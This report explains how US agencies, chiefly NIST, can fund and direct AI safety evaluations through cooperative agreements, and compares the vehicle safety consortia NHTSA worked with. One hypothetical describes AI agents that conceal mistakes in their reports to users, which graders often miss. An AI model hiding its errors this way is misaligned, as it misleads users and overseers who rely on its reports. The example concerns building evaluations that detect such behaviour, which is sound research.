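# Cooperative agreements as a way for the US government to fund and direct AI safety research

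## The 1977 law that separated cooperative agreements from grants and contracts

A cooperative agreement is a US federal award in which an agency pays an outside organization, such as a university or a nonprofit, to do work that serves the public, and the agency's own staff take part in that work. A grant also pays for work that serves the public, but the agency mostly leaves the recipient to do it alone. With a procurement contract, the agency buys something for itself. A 1977 statute set out these distinctions, which now determine how the government can pay outsiders for research on AI safety.

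The main agency in this field is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory in the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Under the *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* (1901), as amended, NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops test methods and helps industry with measurement. It also works with companies and private bodies on voluntary consensus standards, which are technical documents that interested parties agree on in a standards body. These standards are binding only if a law or contract makes them so. NIST lists terminology, testing methods, security and training data among the AI subjects that urgently need standards.

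NIST's center for testing advanced AI models began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find the phrase more aspirational than accurate. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

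An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does so, or what harm it could cause. In some evaluations, software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. Others need human volunteers, for instance to test whether people with an AI model do better at a task than people without one. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", which is one reason to pay outside researchers to develop them.

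### Why Congress acted

Before 1978, no general statute specified when agencies should use a grant or a contract, and officials often treated the two as interchangeable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, described the results in *Agencies Need Better Guidance for Choosing Among Contracts, Grants, and Cooperative Agreements* (1981). Some officials bought things with grants to avoid the competition that procurement rules require. Others ran assistance like a contract and imposed heavy controls and paperwork on recipients. Meanwhile, federal aid to state and local governments rose from $24 billion in 1970 to about $90 billion in fiscal year 1980.

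The idea of a third category came from the Commission on Government Procurement, which Congress set up in 1969 and which reported in 1972. The commission found that agencies sometimes needed to be more involved with a recipient than was customary under a grant, and that they used contracts to get that involvement. A cooperative agreement would let them take part without treating the award as a purchase. Congress adopted the category without choosing between two kinds of involvement that GAO saw in the commission's report: officials working alongside the recipient, and officials monitoring the recipient closely to make sure the program met its objectives.

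President Ford vetoed a first version of the bill in October 1976; the papers are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's file *Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1976* (1976). The next Congress passed the *Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977* (1978), which President Carter signed on February 3, 1978. In the act's opening findings, Congress blamed uncertainty about the meaning of "contract", "grant" and "cooperative agreement" for "inconsistencies, confusion, inefficiency, and waste" in the agencies and among the organizations they paid.

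### Whether the government is buying something

The rules are now in chapter 63 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2022). An official must first identify the principal purpose of the relationship. If the agency mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's "direct benefit or use", section 6303 requires a procurement contract. If it mainly wants to transfer something of value so that the recipient can carry out a public purpose of "support or stimulation", the award is assistance, and the official turns to sections 6304 and 6305.

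Section 6303 also lets an agency use a contract whenever it decides, in a specific instance, that a contract is appropriate, but no section lets it treat a purchase as assistance.

Most of the trouble with the law since then has come from the word "benefit". Some officials took it to mean that a contract was necessary only if the government benefited more than anyone else. An official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) defended using a cooperative agreement to have a university evaluate a federal program, arguing that the researchers, the people in the program and the general public together gained more than the government did. Other officials thought a contract was necessary only if the government itself received the product. The Community Services Administration wanted a firm to write guidance manuals for local agencies, and argued that this was not a purchase because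 the manuals would go to those agencies.

GAO rejected both readings and looked to the government's purpose in dealing with the organization it pays. If the agency wants the firm's services, it is buying them, no matter who receives the manuals. This seems right, if only because a rule based on who benefits most would leave very little for contracts to cover, since almost any decent public research benefits the public more than the office that paid for it.

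Purpose is harder to observe than benefit, though, and officials need something they can check. In its guidance page *The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks whether EPA identified the need, whether EPA provided the specifications, or whether the applicant is doing the project for its own purposes, with only an incidental benefit to EPA.

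The 1977 law's distinction applies to research too. In *Financial Assistance or Procurement*, a legal memo for the Department of Commerce, Sharp (1998) warned that many program officials wrongly assume that research by a university or nonprofit must be funded through a grant or cooperative agreement. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already told agencies in 1978 to look at the character of the transaction, not the type of activity or recipient. In its 2025 research funding notice, NIST also warned applicants that a grant or cooperative agreement is the wrong way to fund products or services meant mainly for direct federal use.

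Agencies still have wide discretion. According to Sharp, a reviewing body will overturn an agency's choice of instrument only if the choice had no rational basis. From a 1980 telephone survey of 384 federal programs, GAO estimated that 77 percent of officials mixed the Act's criteria with their own, such as what recipients preferred, and that 8 percent did not rely on the Act's criteria at all. There are no comparable figures for how officials choose today.

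Challenges sometimes succeed. In *B-227084.5* (1987), GAO concluded that the Maritime Administration should have used a contract, not a cooperative agreement, for a research facility that would mainly serve the government's needs. A decade later, a company called TMC sued the Department of Commerce after losing a competition for a subcontract under one of the department's cooperative agreements with a nonprofit. TMC argued that the agreement was a ruse to get around procurement law. The court let the challenge go ahead, and the department itself determined that the subcontracted work mainly met a need of its own bureau and belonged under a direct contract.

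### Whether the agency expects substantial involvement

For an award that counts as assistance, section 6304 prescribes a grant if the agency expects no "substantial involvement" in the work, and section 6305 prescribes a cooperative agreement if it does. The Act does not define the phrase. Congress wanted the instrument to develop with experience and left the details to OMB, whose first guidelines left much unsettled. Two years after OMB issued them, GAO admitted that its own auditors, agency officials and OMB did not clearly understand what a cooperative agreement was or when to use one.

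The Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) explains in *Grants/Contracts Differences* that substantial involvement in research most often means that federal staff either manage how money and other resources move between sub-projects or institutions, or take part in the research themselves. Ordinary oversight, such as reading progress reports, does not count.

As a stopgap, GAO proposed in 1981 that each agency work out what level of involvement was normal for its programs and use a cooperative agreement when it planned to be more involved than that. GAO conceded that one agency might then call a relationship a grant while another called the same relationship a cooperative agreement. This inconsistency matters less because the same government-wide rules, the Uniform Guidance, cover both. An agency's power over a cooperative agreement depends much more on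 the terms it writes into the award than on the label.

An agency's close involvement in the work does not turn a purchase into assistance. A Justice Department auditor once reviewed a plan by the National Institute of Corrections to have an accounting firm pay its bills under a cooperative agreement. He thought the institute was plainly buying a service, but hesitated to object because its staff would be closely involved with the firm. GAO replied that the degree of involvement "does not matter" in deciding whether an arrangement is a purchase or assistance.

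### Where the authority to spend comes from

The 1977 Act sorts awards into types but does not authorize any agency to make them. A Department of Energy lawyer, whom GAO quoted with approval, said the Act "is not a 'bootstrap'". An agency must first find its authority in the statute behind the program, and the Act then determines which instrument fits.

In 1979, the Rural Electrification Administration cited the 1977 Act to support a grant to a cable manufacturer to develop a splice closure for buried telephone lines. The agency's telephone statute let it make loans to organizations that provided, or planned to provide, rural telephone service. In GAO's view, the agency had no authority to make a grant or to fund that recipient. Sharp explains that an agency's mission implies the power to buy what it needs to carry out that mission, but Congress must clearly authorize the agency to provide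 assistance.

NIST has two sources for that authority. Section 2(b)(4) of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 272(b)(4)) lets it enter into contracts, cooperative research and development arrangements, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" as its work requires. In its template for NIST funding notices, the Department of Commerce (2026) tells staff to cite this provision unless the program has its own explicit grant-making authority.

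Congress gave AI its own provision in section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, and added a section on AI standards to NIST's statute (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). Subsection (b)(1) lets NIST's director "support measurement research and development of best practices and voluntary standards" for trustworthy AI. The subjects include the safety and robustness of AI systems, their resistance to adversarial attacks, and auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for safety assurance. Subsection (b)(5) repeats the list of instruments. The word "support" matters because an agency can use a grant or cooperative agreement only where Congress has authorized it to help others do something.

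The section also authorized appropriations of $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million for 2025. It gave no figure for later years, though the power to make awards has no end date. An authorization permits Congress to appropriate money but doesn't provide it, so NIST still depends on later appropriations. In a 2022 law (42 U.S.C. § 18937), Congress also directed NIST to keep carrying out its duties under the 2020 Act and to support standards for "safe and trustworthy" AI.

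### Five instruments compared

The 1977 law does not cover two of the instruments on NIST's list. A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a joint research agreement with a federal laboratory. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it does not pay its partner. Despite the similar name, a CRADA is not a cooperative agreement, and it is authorized by a separate statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a. Organizations that join NIST's AI consortium sign a CRADA.

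An "other transaction" is defined mostly by what it is not. In a funding notice for a manufacturing institute, NIST described its planned award as an agreement that was not a procurement contract, grant, lease, loan, cooperative agreement or CRADA. It reserved the right to use a cooperative agreement instead. Other transactions are attractive because the two sides can negotiate terms that the standard rules would otherwise fix.

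| Instrument | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who may use the results | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | The agency pays the contractor | The agency specifies the work and the contractor must deliver it | The government, which may own the results and restrict publication | Federal Acquisition Regulation |
| Grant | The agency pays all or part of the cost | The recipient, within the scope it proposed | The recipient owns the results and usually publishes them; the government keeps rights to use them | Uniform Guidance |
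| Cooperative agreement | The agency pays all or part of the cost | The recipient, with agency staff taking part as the award provides | As for a grant, subject to the award's terms | Uniform Guidance |
| CRADA | Each side covers its own costs; the partner may pay the laboratory, never the reverse | Both sides, under a joint research plan | Both sides, as the agreement divides the rights | 15 U.S.C. 3710a and the agreement |
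| Other transaction | Usually the agency, sometimes with a contribution from the partner | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names | The authorizing statute and the agreement |

### An example: testing whether AI helps with dangerous chemistry

Suppose an agency wants to know whether AI models help untrained people plan the synthesis of a dangerous chemical. Researchers call this kind of effect "uplift", and on November 24, 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring it, announced as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In the agency's experiment, one group of volunteers gets an AI model, another gets an ordinary search engine, and chemists grade the plans that each group writes. The experiment might look the same under a grant, a contract or a cooperative agreement, and which of them is right depends on the facts around the experiment.

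If CAISSI needs an evaluation of one particular model by a fixed date, writes the protocol, picks the model and will use the report in its own advice to other agencies, it is making a purchase. It therefore needs a contract, even if a university does the work, the team later publishes a paper and CAISSI's chemists are present every day. GAO's reasoning about the accounting firm also applies, because leading such evaluations is one of CAISSI's own tasks and an outsider who performs one for it is doing the center's job. If the work were classified, that alone would require a contract, since OSTI lists classified work as something that must be done under a contract rather than a grant.

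Suppose a university chemist proposes to develop a better way of measuring uplift that any laboratory or company could use. NIST funds the work and reads the annual reports. This is a grant, because the purpose is to support research in the public interest and NIST does not expect to take part.

The same project becomes a cooperative agreement if NIST's scientists will help design the tasks, run some of the sessions in their own laboratory, and decide with the university how to divide the money between sites. Its purpose is the same, but NIST expects to be more involved.

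A CRADA would suit a project when nobody needs funding from NIST. For example, an AI developer might provide the model, its engineers and the budget for volunteers, while NIST provides chemists and secure computers, and the two study the results together.

If the university finishes its method under the cooperative agreement and CAISSI adopts it the following month, that alone should not turn the award into a purchase, because the method was for everyone and CAISSI is one user among many. But if CAISSI then asks the university to run the method on five models that CAISSI chooses and to send it the scores privately, the work meets the agency's own need and follows its specification. OSTI warns that "requirements could convert a grant into a contract", and the same risk applies to a cooperative agreement, where agency staff are close enough to the work to keep adding requests. The safer course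 is to split the project, with a cooperative agreement for developing the method and a contract for the five tests. Section 6308 allows that kind of split even within a single jointly financed project, provided that the money comes from more than one program or appropriation.

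## How award terms let an agency direct the work

The terms of a cooperative agreement, together with the Uniform Guidance, determine what agency staff can decide and when.

In most awards, the agency publishes a funding notice, chooses a recipient and agrees on a work plan with it. The recipient then works for several years while the agency pays, reads reports and approves certain changes, and at the end they close the accounts. The agency has the most discretion before it signs and each time a new year's money comes due. Between those points, the Uniform Guidance restricts the agency more than one might expect.

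### The rules in force

The Uniform Guidance is part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its full title is *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards*. OMB published the current revision in April 2024, and it took effect that October.

On May 29, 2026, OMB proposed another rewrite of its grant rules in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Forty-one other agencies joined the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding law signed on September 2 bars OMB from issuing the rule, or anything substantially similar, through December 11. In early December an advocacy page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned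 that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. For now, the 2024 text governs.

### Writing the notice and choosing the recipient

The agency has the most say over the direction of the research in the funding notice, because it writes the notice alone. It picks the problem, the kinds of organization that may apply, the length of the project and the size of the awards. It also has to tell applicants how its staff will take part. NIST's template, *Notice of Funding Opportunity*, has a standard sentence stating that NIST's involvement will generally include collaboration with the recipient in "developing and implementing the approved scope of work".

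That wording is very loose. It could cover a NIST scientist redesigning half of a test or joining a monthly phone call. NIST used the same sentence in May 2026 in its notice for the *Standards Coordination Office Curricula Development Cooperative Agreement Program* (2026), which offered universities up to $95,000 each to develop courses about standards. The program started with grants in fiscal year 2012, and NIST switched to cooperative agreements a year later to work more closely with recipients. Other parts of the notice set firmer obligations, requiring recipients to attend two one-day workshops and write a final paper of about ten pages, and allowing NIST staff to review any proposed publication before its release.

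Other agencies describe their involvement more specifically. ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology, lists "approving entry into a subsequent phase of a project" as part of its involvement, and it approves advisory committee members where a program requires a committee. An applicant can therefore see that the project could stall at the end of a phase, and plan for it. For an AI evaluation that takes years to build, a clause like ONC's seems better for both sides than NIST's, under which the recipient finds out later what "collaboration" means.

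In the curriculum competition, three independent reviewers score each application, and NIST ranks the applications by average score. A selecting official then recommends winners, considering the ranking, the available money and the "selection factors" in the notice. An official who wants to pass over a higher-ranked applicant therefore needs a reason already in the notice. When NIST makes an award without a competition, reviewers advise the official on the application's technical soundness and merits, and the official has no ranking to consider.

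Applicants sometimes offer cost sharing, in which they cover part of the cost themselves or find a third party to contribute money, equipment or staff time. Under the eCFR's *Post Federal Award Requirements*, agencies should not expect voluntary cost sharing for research grants, and cannot credit it in merit review unless a statute or agency regulation allows that and the notice mentions it. In the curriculum program, which does not fund research, NIST tells reviewers to give no credit for cost sharing but lets the selecting official consider it. Applicants have reason to be careful with such offers, because NIST treats a voluntary contribution in a winning proposal as binding, and auditors can examine it as they do federal money.

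### Settling the plan and working on it together

Before signing, the agency and the applicant agree on the scope of work, the budget and the key staff. The recipient will later need permission to change many of these. The agency can also sign before every requirement is met and delay the start of work. For example, if an applicant's plan for storing and sharing data is inadequate, NIST can make the award on condition that no research begins until its grants officer is satisfied.

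NIST must also approve research on people, including AI evaluations that use volunteers. The recipient's own ethics board reviews the study, but the recipient can't start that part of the work or spend money on it until the grants officer approves it in writing. NIST reviews later changes to the study too.

An applicant who wants to work with a NIST scientist describes the collaboration in the application and names the scientist, if known. NIST's managers decide whether to allow it, and if they refuse, NIST removes the collaboration before reviewers see the application. An approved collaboration does not affect the application's chance of winning. NIST covers its own staff costs, so the applicant leaves them out of the budget.

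Once the project starts, this joint work probably gives NIST more influence over the science than any of its formal powers. A NIST scientist who helps write the tasks and decide how to score them shapes the evaluation long before anyone asks for the agency's approval.

### Changes that need approval

Under *§ 200.308 Revision of budget and program plans*, a recipient needs the agency's written approval before it does any of the following:

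- changes the scope or objective of the project, even if the budget stays the same
- replaces key staff whom the award identifies by name or position
- lets the project leader step away for more than three months, or cut the time spent on the award by 25 percent
- pays partners for activities that were not in the approved application
- changes the total amount of cost sharing

The full list also covers requests for more money and most extensions of time. The agency should answer within 30 days, or state in writing when it will decide.

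These powers mostly let the agency reject what the recipient proposes. If the lead researcher leaves, NIST can reject the proposed replacement but can't choose its own. The same section also bars agencies from adding other prior-approval requirements without OMB's permission, unless the Uniform Guidance already provides for them. Recipients of research awards have some extra freedom. Unless the agency's regulations or the award provide otherwise, they can carry unspent money into the next budget period without asking, and can usually extend the project once by up to 12 months.

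ONC's approval between phases is in slight tension with the limit on extra approvals. An agency can probably require this kind of checkpoint if it describes it in both the notice and the award, since the recipient accepted it and a cooperative agreement is by definition one in which the agency expects to be involved. The agency would have a weaker case for a new checkpoint added in the third year. A simpler way to get the same result is to make each phase last one budget year and decide at the end of it whether to pay for the next.

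### Releasing money each year

When NIST approves a multi-year project, it usually funds only the first year. Under its template, further funding is at NIST's "sole discretion" and depends on satisfactory performance, continued relevance to the mission and priorities of the NIST office concerned, and available money. NIST's award to the standards body ASTM International also includes an annual review.

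The yearly decision on whether to continue funding is the agency's strongest regular control, because it lets the agency stop a project without accusing the recipient of anything. A recipient can do excellent work and still lose the next year's money if NIST's priorities change. Researchers who need to hire staff for three years or sign a long contract for computing carry that risk.

NIST can also give up this control by fully funding an award in the first year, as it does with its $95,000 curriculum awards. This saves paperwork on small sums but leaves no later payment to bargain over.

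### Reports, special conditions and withheld payments

The rules on reports are in *§ 200.329 Monitoring and reporting program performance*. An agency can ask for performance reports at most every quarter and at least once a year, and NIST's default is every six months. Reports should compare the recipient's results with the award's objectives and explain any missed goals. If a problem threatens a milestone, the recipient must tell the agency without waiting for the next report and explain how it plans to fix the problem. Agency staff may visit the site, and they have a right to see records connected with the award and to interview the people doing the work.

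If a recipient breaks the terms, the agency starts with "specific conditions". It might require reports more often than quarterly, or reimburse the recipient for its spending instead of paying in advance. *§ 200.339 Remedies for noncompliance* lets the agency go further only if it decides that such conditions can't fix the problem. It can then withhold payment until the recipient corrects the problem, refuse to cover the costs involved, suspend or terminate the award, or withhold continuation funding. In serious cases, it can start proceedings to bar the organization from federal awards.

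During a project, an agency must pay allowable costs unless the recipient has broken the award terms or is behind on a debt to the United States, or a statute or regulation requires otherwise. It can't withhold payment just because it is unhappy with the research. Once the recipient complies again, the agency must release what it withheld. A NIST official can therefore decline to fund year four of a project for broad policy reasons but has much less freedom to withhold payment for year three.

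### Termination and closeout

*§ 200.340 Termination* lists four ways to end an award early. The agency can terminate the award if the recipient broke its terms, or the two sides can agree to end it. The recipient can end it by giving written notice and its reasons. The agency can also terminate the award under the award's own terms, which can allow termination, "to the extent authorized by law", when the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

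NIST's template includes that last ground, but with "affects" in place of the regulation's "effectuates", presumably by mistake. The agency must state its termination provisions clearly in the award. Recipients have gone to court over how far the priorities ground reaches. The proposed rewrite, which follows a 2025 executive order on grantmaking, would go further. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, it would let an agency terminate an award whenever that is in the agency's interest, judged by its priorities at the time.

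A recipient accused of breaking the terms must get a chance to object and submit information in its defense. The eCFR text ties this right to remedies for noncompliance, so a recipient that loses its award because priorities changed may have a weaker claim to a hearing of its objections. After termination, the recipient can still charge for commitments it properly made beforehand, as long as it didn't make them in anticipation of the termination and the award would otherwise have covered them. For example, it could charge for payments it had promised to volunteers it had already signed up.

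When any award ends, the recipient has 120 days to submit its final reports and must return unspent money. After closeout, the agency can still disallow costs and demand repayment based on a later audit, generally for three years after the final financial report.

### What the recipient keeps

NIST cannot use the award to buy services for itself, however closely it works on the project. The researchers remain employees of the recipient, which hires them, sets their hours, assigns their work and is responsible for overseeing the project. NIST's scientists can argue for a different design, but they can't give the recipient's researchers orders.

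Under *§ 200.315 Intangible property*, the recipient owns the intangible property it acquires under the award, including patents, copyrights and data. The agency keeps a free, permanent license to use copyrighted work for federal purposes and to let others do the same. The government may also obtain, publish or otherwise use the data. For an AI evaluation, the recipient owns the questions, the scoring software and the results, while NIST can get copies and use them in its own work. Separate federal regulations cover inventions.

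If a NIST employee makes all or part of an invention during the project, the government may keep its ownership rights in it, and NIST may put it in the public domain. A recipient that hopes to sell its testing software should therefore work out early which parts NIST's engineers will write.

Ownership also affects secrecy. Evaluation builders often keep test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government documents. It generally doesn't cover records that stay with the recipient, but once NIST has a copy, someone can request it. NIST would then need an exemption that covers the questions to withhold them. A recipient may therefore prefer to let NIST's staff inspect the questions without taking a copy.

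### Passing money to partners

Large projects usually have a lead organization that holds the award and pays partners through subawards. The Uniform Guidance calls the lead a "pass-through entity" and its partners "subrecipients". The agency deals mainly with the lead, which deals with the partners.

*§ 200.332 Requirements for pass-through entities* gives the lead many of the duties an agency would otherwise have. The lead must include the federal requirements in each subaward, assess each partner's risk of fraud or noncompliance, read partners' reports, and make sure partners correct serious problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grant Pass-Through Entity Oversight of Subrecipients* (2026) gives examples of conditions a lead can impose on a partner, including payment only by reimbursement, mandatory technical assistance, or a pause until performance is acceptable.

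The agency can see a partner's records and interview its staff, and its rights in data cover whatever the partner produces, but in practice it has less control than these rights suggest. A NIST scientist who wants a partner to change an experiment has to persuade the lead, which may have its own reasons to keep the partner happy. NIST also learns of problems later, because the partner reports them to the lead, which then decides how to describe them to NIST. A subaward can itself be a cooperative agreement, and then the lead's staff, rather than NIST's, might be closely involved in the partner's work.

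NIST also has weaker approval powers over partners. The lead needs permission for partner activities outside the approved application, but it can usually replace a partner without asking. An agency can require approval for replacements in the award terms, though the eCFR text discourages this unless the partner's inclusion helped decide the merit review or made the applicant eligible. With the agency's approval, a lead can also make fixed-amount subawards of up to $500,000. The partner then gets an agreed sum whatever its actual costs, and the lead judges the partner mainly by its results.

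An agency that wants a particular partner should therefore act early. It can make the partner's expertise a criterion in the funding notice, name the partner's scientists as key staff in the award, and ask for a NIST scientist to work directly with that team.

### A hypothetical: a disputed result in a $5 million award

In a hypothetical example, NIST makes a five-year, $5 million cooperative agreement with a nonprofit to build an evaluation of whether AI agents admit their mistakes. The agents do long programming tasks that contain traps and then write a report to the user. Human graders check whether each report discloses what went wrong.

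The nonprofit has four partners. Computer scientists at one university write the tasks, and psychologists at another recruit and study the graders. A software company builds the testing platform, and a statistics institute analyzes the scores. The award uses NIST's standard wording on agency involvement and yearly funding, and it lets NIST review drafts before publication. The budget below is in thousands of dollars.

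| Year | Main work | Nonprofit | Computer scientists | Psychologists | Software company | Statistics institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design tasks and scoring | 360 | 200 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 800 |
| 2 | Build the platform and run a pilot | 400 | 280 | 160 | 180 | 80 | 1,100 |
| 3 | Study the human graders | 400 | 240 | 320 | 140 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 4 | Repeat the tests in other laboratories | 440 | 240 | 200 | 120 | 100 | 1,100 |
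| 5 | Revise and release the evaluation | 400 | 160 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,120 | 800 | 660 | 420 | 5,000 |

The partners receive $3 million of the $5 million. The statistics institute's $420,000 share is small enough for a fixed amount subaward if NIST agrees. An AI developer has also promised free use of its models, worth $300,000, which the nonprofit listed as cost sharing in its application.

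Late in the third year, the psychologists find that graders miss about half of the mistakes that the agents conceal. The pilot scores, which the project has already shared, therefore make the models look more honest than they are. NIST's scientists helped design the grading and have praised it in public. The NIST program officer asks the team to hold the paper for a year while it fixes the method, but the psychologists want to publish now.

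NIST can read the draft, criticize it and ask for more analysis, but the standard wording doesn't give it a veto over publication. NIST might have tried to add a veto to the award, but that could have required OMB's permission as an extra prior approval. A lawyer for NIST might answer that the limit on extra approvals covers only changes to budgets and plans. Agencies also may not restrict public access to a recipient's records about an award unless they can show that the material is sensitive and legally protected, and findings about graders don't meet that test just because they are embarrassing.

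NIST could obtain the data and publish its own analysis, perhaps arguing that the graders had too little training. But it would still have to pay the third year's bills, because the nonprofit has not broken any of the award's terms.

The fourth year is different because NIST has released $3.1 million and still controls the other $1.9 million. If it declined to continue the award, it could cite a change in priorities, and the nonprofit would struggle to show that the paper was the real reason. The nonprofit could point out that the rules require agencies to manage awards in line with constitutional protections, including free speech. It would have a clearer right to object if NIST accused it of noncompliance, so NIST has a good reason to avoid that accusation. If the same dispute arose late in the fifth year, NIST would have no money left to withhold.

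The nonprofit should first tell NIST about the finding in writing, because a flaw in the grading probably threatens later milestones and the nonprofit must report such problems. It could then offer NIST a month to comment and print NIST's objections beside the paper. If relations broke down completely, the nonprofit could end the award, but it would give up its own $840,000 for the last two years and its partners' money.

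The psychologists have less to lose, as only $260,000 of their funding has yet to be paid. They own their data and can write the paper themselves, and NIST has no agreement with them that would let it object. The program officer would have to pressure the nonprofit, which could look for other psychologists for the fourth year but would struggle to justify penalizing them for publishing honest work. The paper would most likely come out after a short delay, with a section on how to improve the grading.

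If the developer's model had scored best in the pilot, the developer might still react to the paper by withdrawing the free access. The nonprofit would then have to find another $300,000 contribution or ask NIST to approve a lower total, while the two were arguing about the paper.

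## Vehicle safety research with carmakers' consortia, from the 2000s

An AI developer that lends its models to an evaluation, as in the example above, helps build a test of its own product. Carmakers have been in a similar position for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the safety standards that new cars in the United States must meet. It also funds research by carmakers that could lead to new standards.

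The early awards were small. NHTSA (1995) offered cooperative agreements of up to three years and at most $500,000 a year each. Companies could apply but could not take a fee or profit. A later agreement with Nissan and the University of Michigan, on lane-change crashes, had a budget of $2.34 million. The government's share was $1 million, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Crash Avoidance Technologies Program (ACAT) II*. Since then, the department has put much more money into two industry consortia, one on drunk driving and the other on cars that communicate by radio.

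### The alcohol sensor program

In 2005, Congress told NHTSA to study sensors that could stop drunk people from driving. The Department of Transportation's Volpe Center concluded in 2007 that light-based sensors were the best candidate for a low-cost device. It also warned that developing them could take up to 20 years, as the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety's *ACTS Submission to Sec. 24220 ANPRM Docket* (2024) recounts.

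The coalition, known as ACTS, is a nonprofit that carmakers fund. In February 2008 it signed a cooperative agreement with NHTSA to create the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). The program has worked on two sensors. One draws in air from around the driver and uses infrared light to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide level shows how much the cabin air has diluted the driver's breath. The other sensor shines near-infrared light into the driver's skin and measures what comes back. The car would not move if the driver were over the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood in every state except Utah.

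ACTS manages the program and pays a research company, KEA Technologies, to run the technical work. A stakeholders team of NHTSA staff, carmakers, states and public interest groups meets regularly to discuss progress and policy. NHTSA's *2018 In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research* (2020) describes a phased plan with a technical review between phases. In the first phase, the program tested three prototypes and kept two. NHTSA therefore takes part in the main decisions, but ACTS and its contractor seem to make most of the daily ones.

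By late 2018, the program's researchers had given alcohol to 137 volunteers and taken more than 9,000 blood samples. Some volunteers drank with a full meal, some drank while exercising, and others had several drinks quickly, as people do at closing time. Alcohol readings from breath and skin rose and fell with the alcohol in the blood.

Taxpayers have covered most of the cost. By the end of fiscal year 2022, carmakers had provided $14.9 million of the $70.2 million spent, or 21 percent, according to NHTSA's 2023 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. That is about $1 million a year from a group whose members sell most of the new cars in the country. General Motors also donated 40 Chevrolet Malibus, worth $1.3 million, for road tests.

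NHTSA and ACTS arranged for ACTS, as the recipient, to own all the results, rather than its members or the companies developing the sensors. Otherwise, one carmaker or supplier could have used a patent to block the others. ACTS will license a "reference design", a package of specifications and drawings, to any qualified manufacturer on the same terms. It doesn't plan to make sensors itself.

The dates have slipped several times:

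| Sensor | Earlier target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breath sensor for fleets, which the driver must blow toward | End of 2020 | ACTS released it in December 2021, and the first products followed in 2023 |
| Breath sensor for ordinary cars, which needs no action by the driver | 2024, later the end of 2025 | ACTS expects a finished design in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Touch sensor | 2023 for fleets, 2025 for ordinary cars | ACTS suspended work in April 2025 |

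On the DADSS website, ACTS blames "major delays in funding" for the suspension and says it used the remaining money to finish the breath sensor.

### From voluntary product to overdue rule

For its first 13 years, DADSS was not meant to produce a regulation. *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)* (Monk, 2012), a NHTSA official's conference slides, described the agreement as supporting a "non-regulatory, market-based approach". NHTSA expected drivers to buy the sensor as an option, so the program also studied how to make it appealing.

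Congress changed the goal in November 2021, when Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the Secretary of Transportation three years to require technology in new passenger vehicles that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The law allows an extension of up to three years if a standard can't yet meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. In January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, reported that NHTSA had still not issued a rule by late October.

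NHTSA's main reason is accuracy. Its latest report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), estimates that a system that was right 99.9 percent of the time could still make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, either stranding sober drivers or letting drunk ones drive. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so one mistake per thousand trips would come to 227 million. The agency's lower figure presumably assumes that sensors rarely misjudge people who have drunk nothing. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to be close to 99.9 percent accurate.

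The second problem is how to test compliance. Vehicle safety law requires an objective test, so that a carmaker can know before selling a car whether it will pass. Giving alcohol to volunteers for every test would be slow and expensive, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. It still needs to learn how a real car's cabin affects the readings, but no production car has a built-in touch or breath sensor, so NHTSA has no suitable car for this research. Carmakers have little reason to install the sensors before a rule requires them, and NHTSA says it can't propose the rule until it has settled such questions.

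### Cars that communicate by radio

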